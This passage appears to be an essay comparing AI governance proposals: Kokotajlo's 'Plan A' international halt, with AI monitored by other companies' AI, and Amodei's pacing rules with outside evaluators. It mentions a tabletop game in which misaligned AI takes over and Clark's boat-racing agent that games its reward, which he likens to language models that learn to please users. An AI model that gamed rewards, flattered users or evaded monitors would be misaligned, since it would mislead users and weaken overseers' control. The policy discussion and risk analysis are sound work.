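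In the mid-2030s, the countries stop advancing AI once it is about as capable as the best human experts. They keep these systems in guarded data centres, monitor them with AI from other companies, and put them to work on alignment. *The Problem* argues that AI is unlikely to stay at this level for long on its own, because connecting more chips is sometimes enough to make it more powerful. The governments would therefore have to enforce the stop for years, and for longer if alignment remained unsolved.

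The authors give the plan, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of adoption, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even then. He thinks that losing control of AI is more likely than not if companies keep racing. Suppose the risk without the plan is 60% and the plan has a 10% chance of adoption. The overall risk is then

0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 60% = 55.5%.

By these figures, a detailed plan lowers the risk by 4.5 percentage points. That would be an enormous achievement, but nobody who accepted the figures would be optimistic about the outcome.

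Kokotajlo also describes how the deal could fail. He told 80,000 Hours that regulators would most likely approve an AI system they wrongly believed to be safe, probably in the early years of the deal. His next worry is that the deal would break down. His team has played out the future of AI as a tabletop game about a hundred times, and games that began with something like Plan A went better on average. In one that went badly, the countries limited computing power without opening their research to inspection. They made little progress on alignment over several years, then a new government removed the limits and misaligned AI took over. Such games help people discover weaknesses, but the players' assumptions shape the results, so the games can't be used to estimate probabilities.

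Critics have suggested other ways the plan could fail. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement on LessWrong argued that researchers might discover a method so efficient that superintelligence could run on modest hardware, which would make guarding the big data centres useless. Another commenter replied that the plan includes significant attempts to slow the discovery of better methods. The first reader still wanted legal limits on sharing such discoveries, but Kokotajlo feared that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

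*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects, more basically, that inspectors can show that a country has broken the agreement but can't give it a reason to stay in as leaders and the balance of power change. The two sides would also have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring equipment and each other's first declarations, and many of the necessary systems don't exist yet. This is the plan's weakest point. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it. That might make an offer more credible, but it would not keep either country in the deal ten years later.

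He also gives conditions under which he would change his mind, which an attitude alone does not provide. If agreements could reliably last for decades, he would lean towards a much longer halt. If a ten-year slowdown meant simply trusting China not to cheat, he would want something faster.

Alexander writes that he had been close to despair for a year or two and that Plan A feels like the best hope of doing something good. In the scenario, AI cures cancer by 2035 and economies grow faster than most accelerationists expect, so he thinks it should please both sides. He calls this a coincidence and jokes that he can attribute it only to divine benevolence. A conclusion's broad appeal is no reason to scrutinise it less, though he says the authors would recommend going slower if safety required it. Semafor reports that accelerationists still criticised the plan, although Kokotajlo insisted that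 he and his colleagues were "not exactly de-growthers".

### Amodei's move from a vision to pacing

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) mainly described a good future with AI, and gave only a general idea of how to reach it safely. Amodei thought AI might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, and he hoped for similar gains against poverty and mental illness. He said he usually concentrated on risks because they stood between people and this future.

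His colleague Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a speech the following year that he was optimistic about how fast AI would develop and about people's ability to align it, and also "deeply afraid" (Clark, 2025, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*). He recalled an AI that he and Amodei had written about at OpenAI in 2016. Researchers had trained it to play a boat-racing game, and it drove its boat in circles, repeatedly setting the boat on fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race. Clark saw the same problem in language models that learn to please users.

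He proposed that the public force AI companies to publish what they know about jobs, users' mental health and misaligned systems. People could tell this was failing if companies withheld the data or outsiders kept discovering serious problems the companies had not reported. But even if a company did publish a bad result, nobody would be obliged to stop.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes giving governments that power. He wants the law to require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block dangerous training. He opposes a general pause, but would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

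Kokotajlo had said in July that three months was nowhere near enough to solve alignment, even with help from expert-level AI. Amodei's wait is meant only to let people examine one model before it helps build another. A short delay can still be worthwhile. In the earlier example, a wait that loses 1 unit of value and removes a tenth of the risk is worthwhile above the same 0.9% threshold as a wait that loses 5 and halves the risk. The case for waiting is much weaker if evaluators cannot detect the most dangerous faults in 90 days, because the wait would then remove very little risk.

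Before relying on the rule, governments could ask researchers to train models with hidden faults and see how many the evaluators find in the time allowed. They could also decide in advance which results would block a training run, so that a company with billions of dollars at stake could not argue afterwards that a failed test did not matter.
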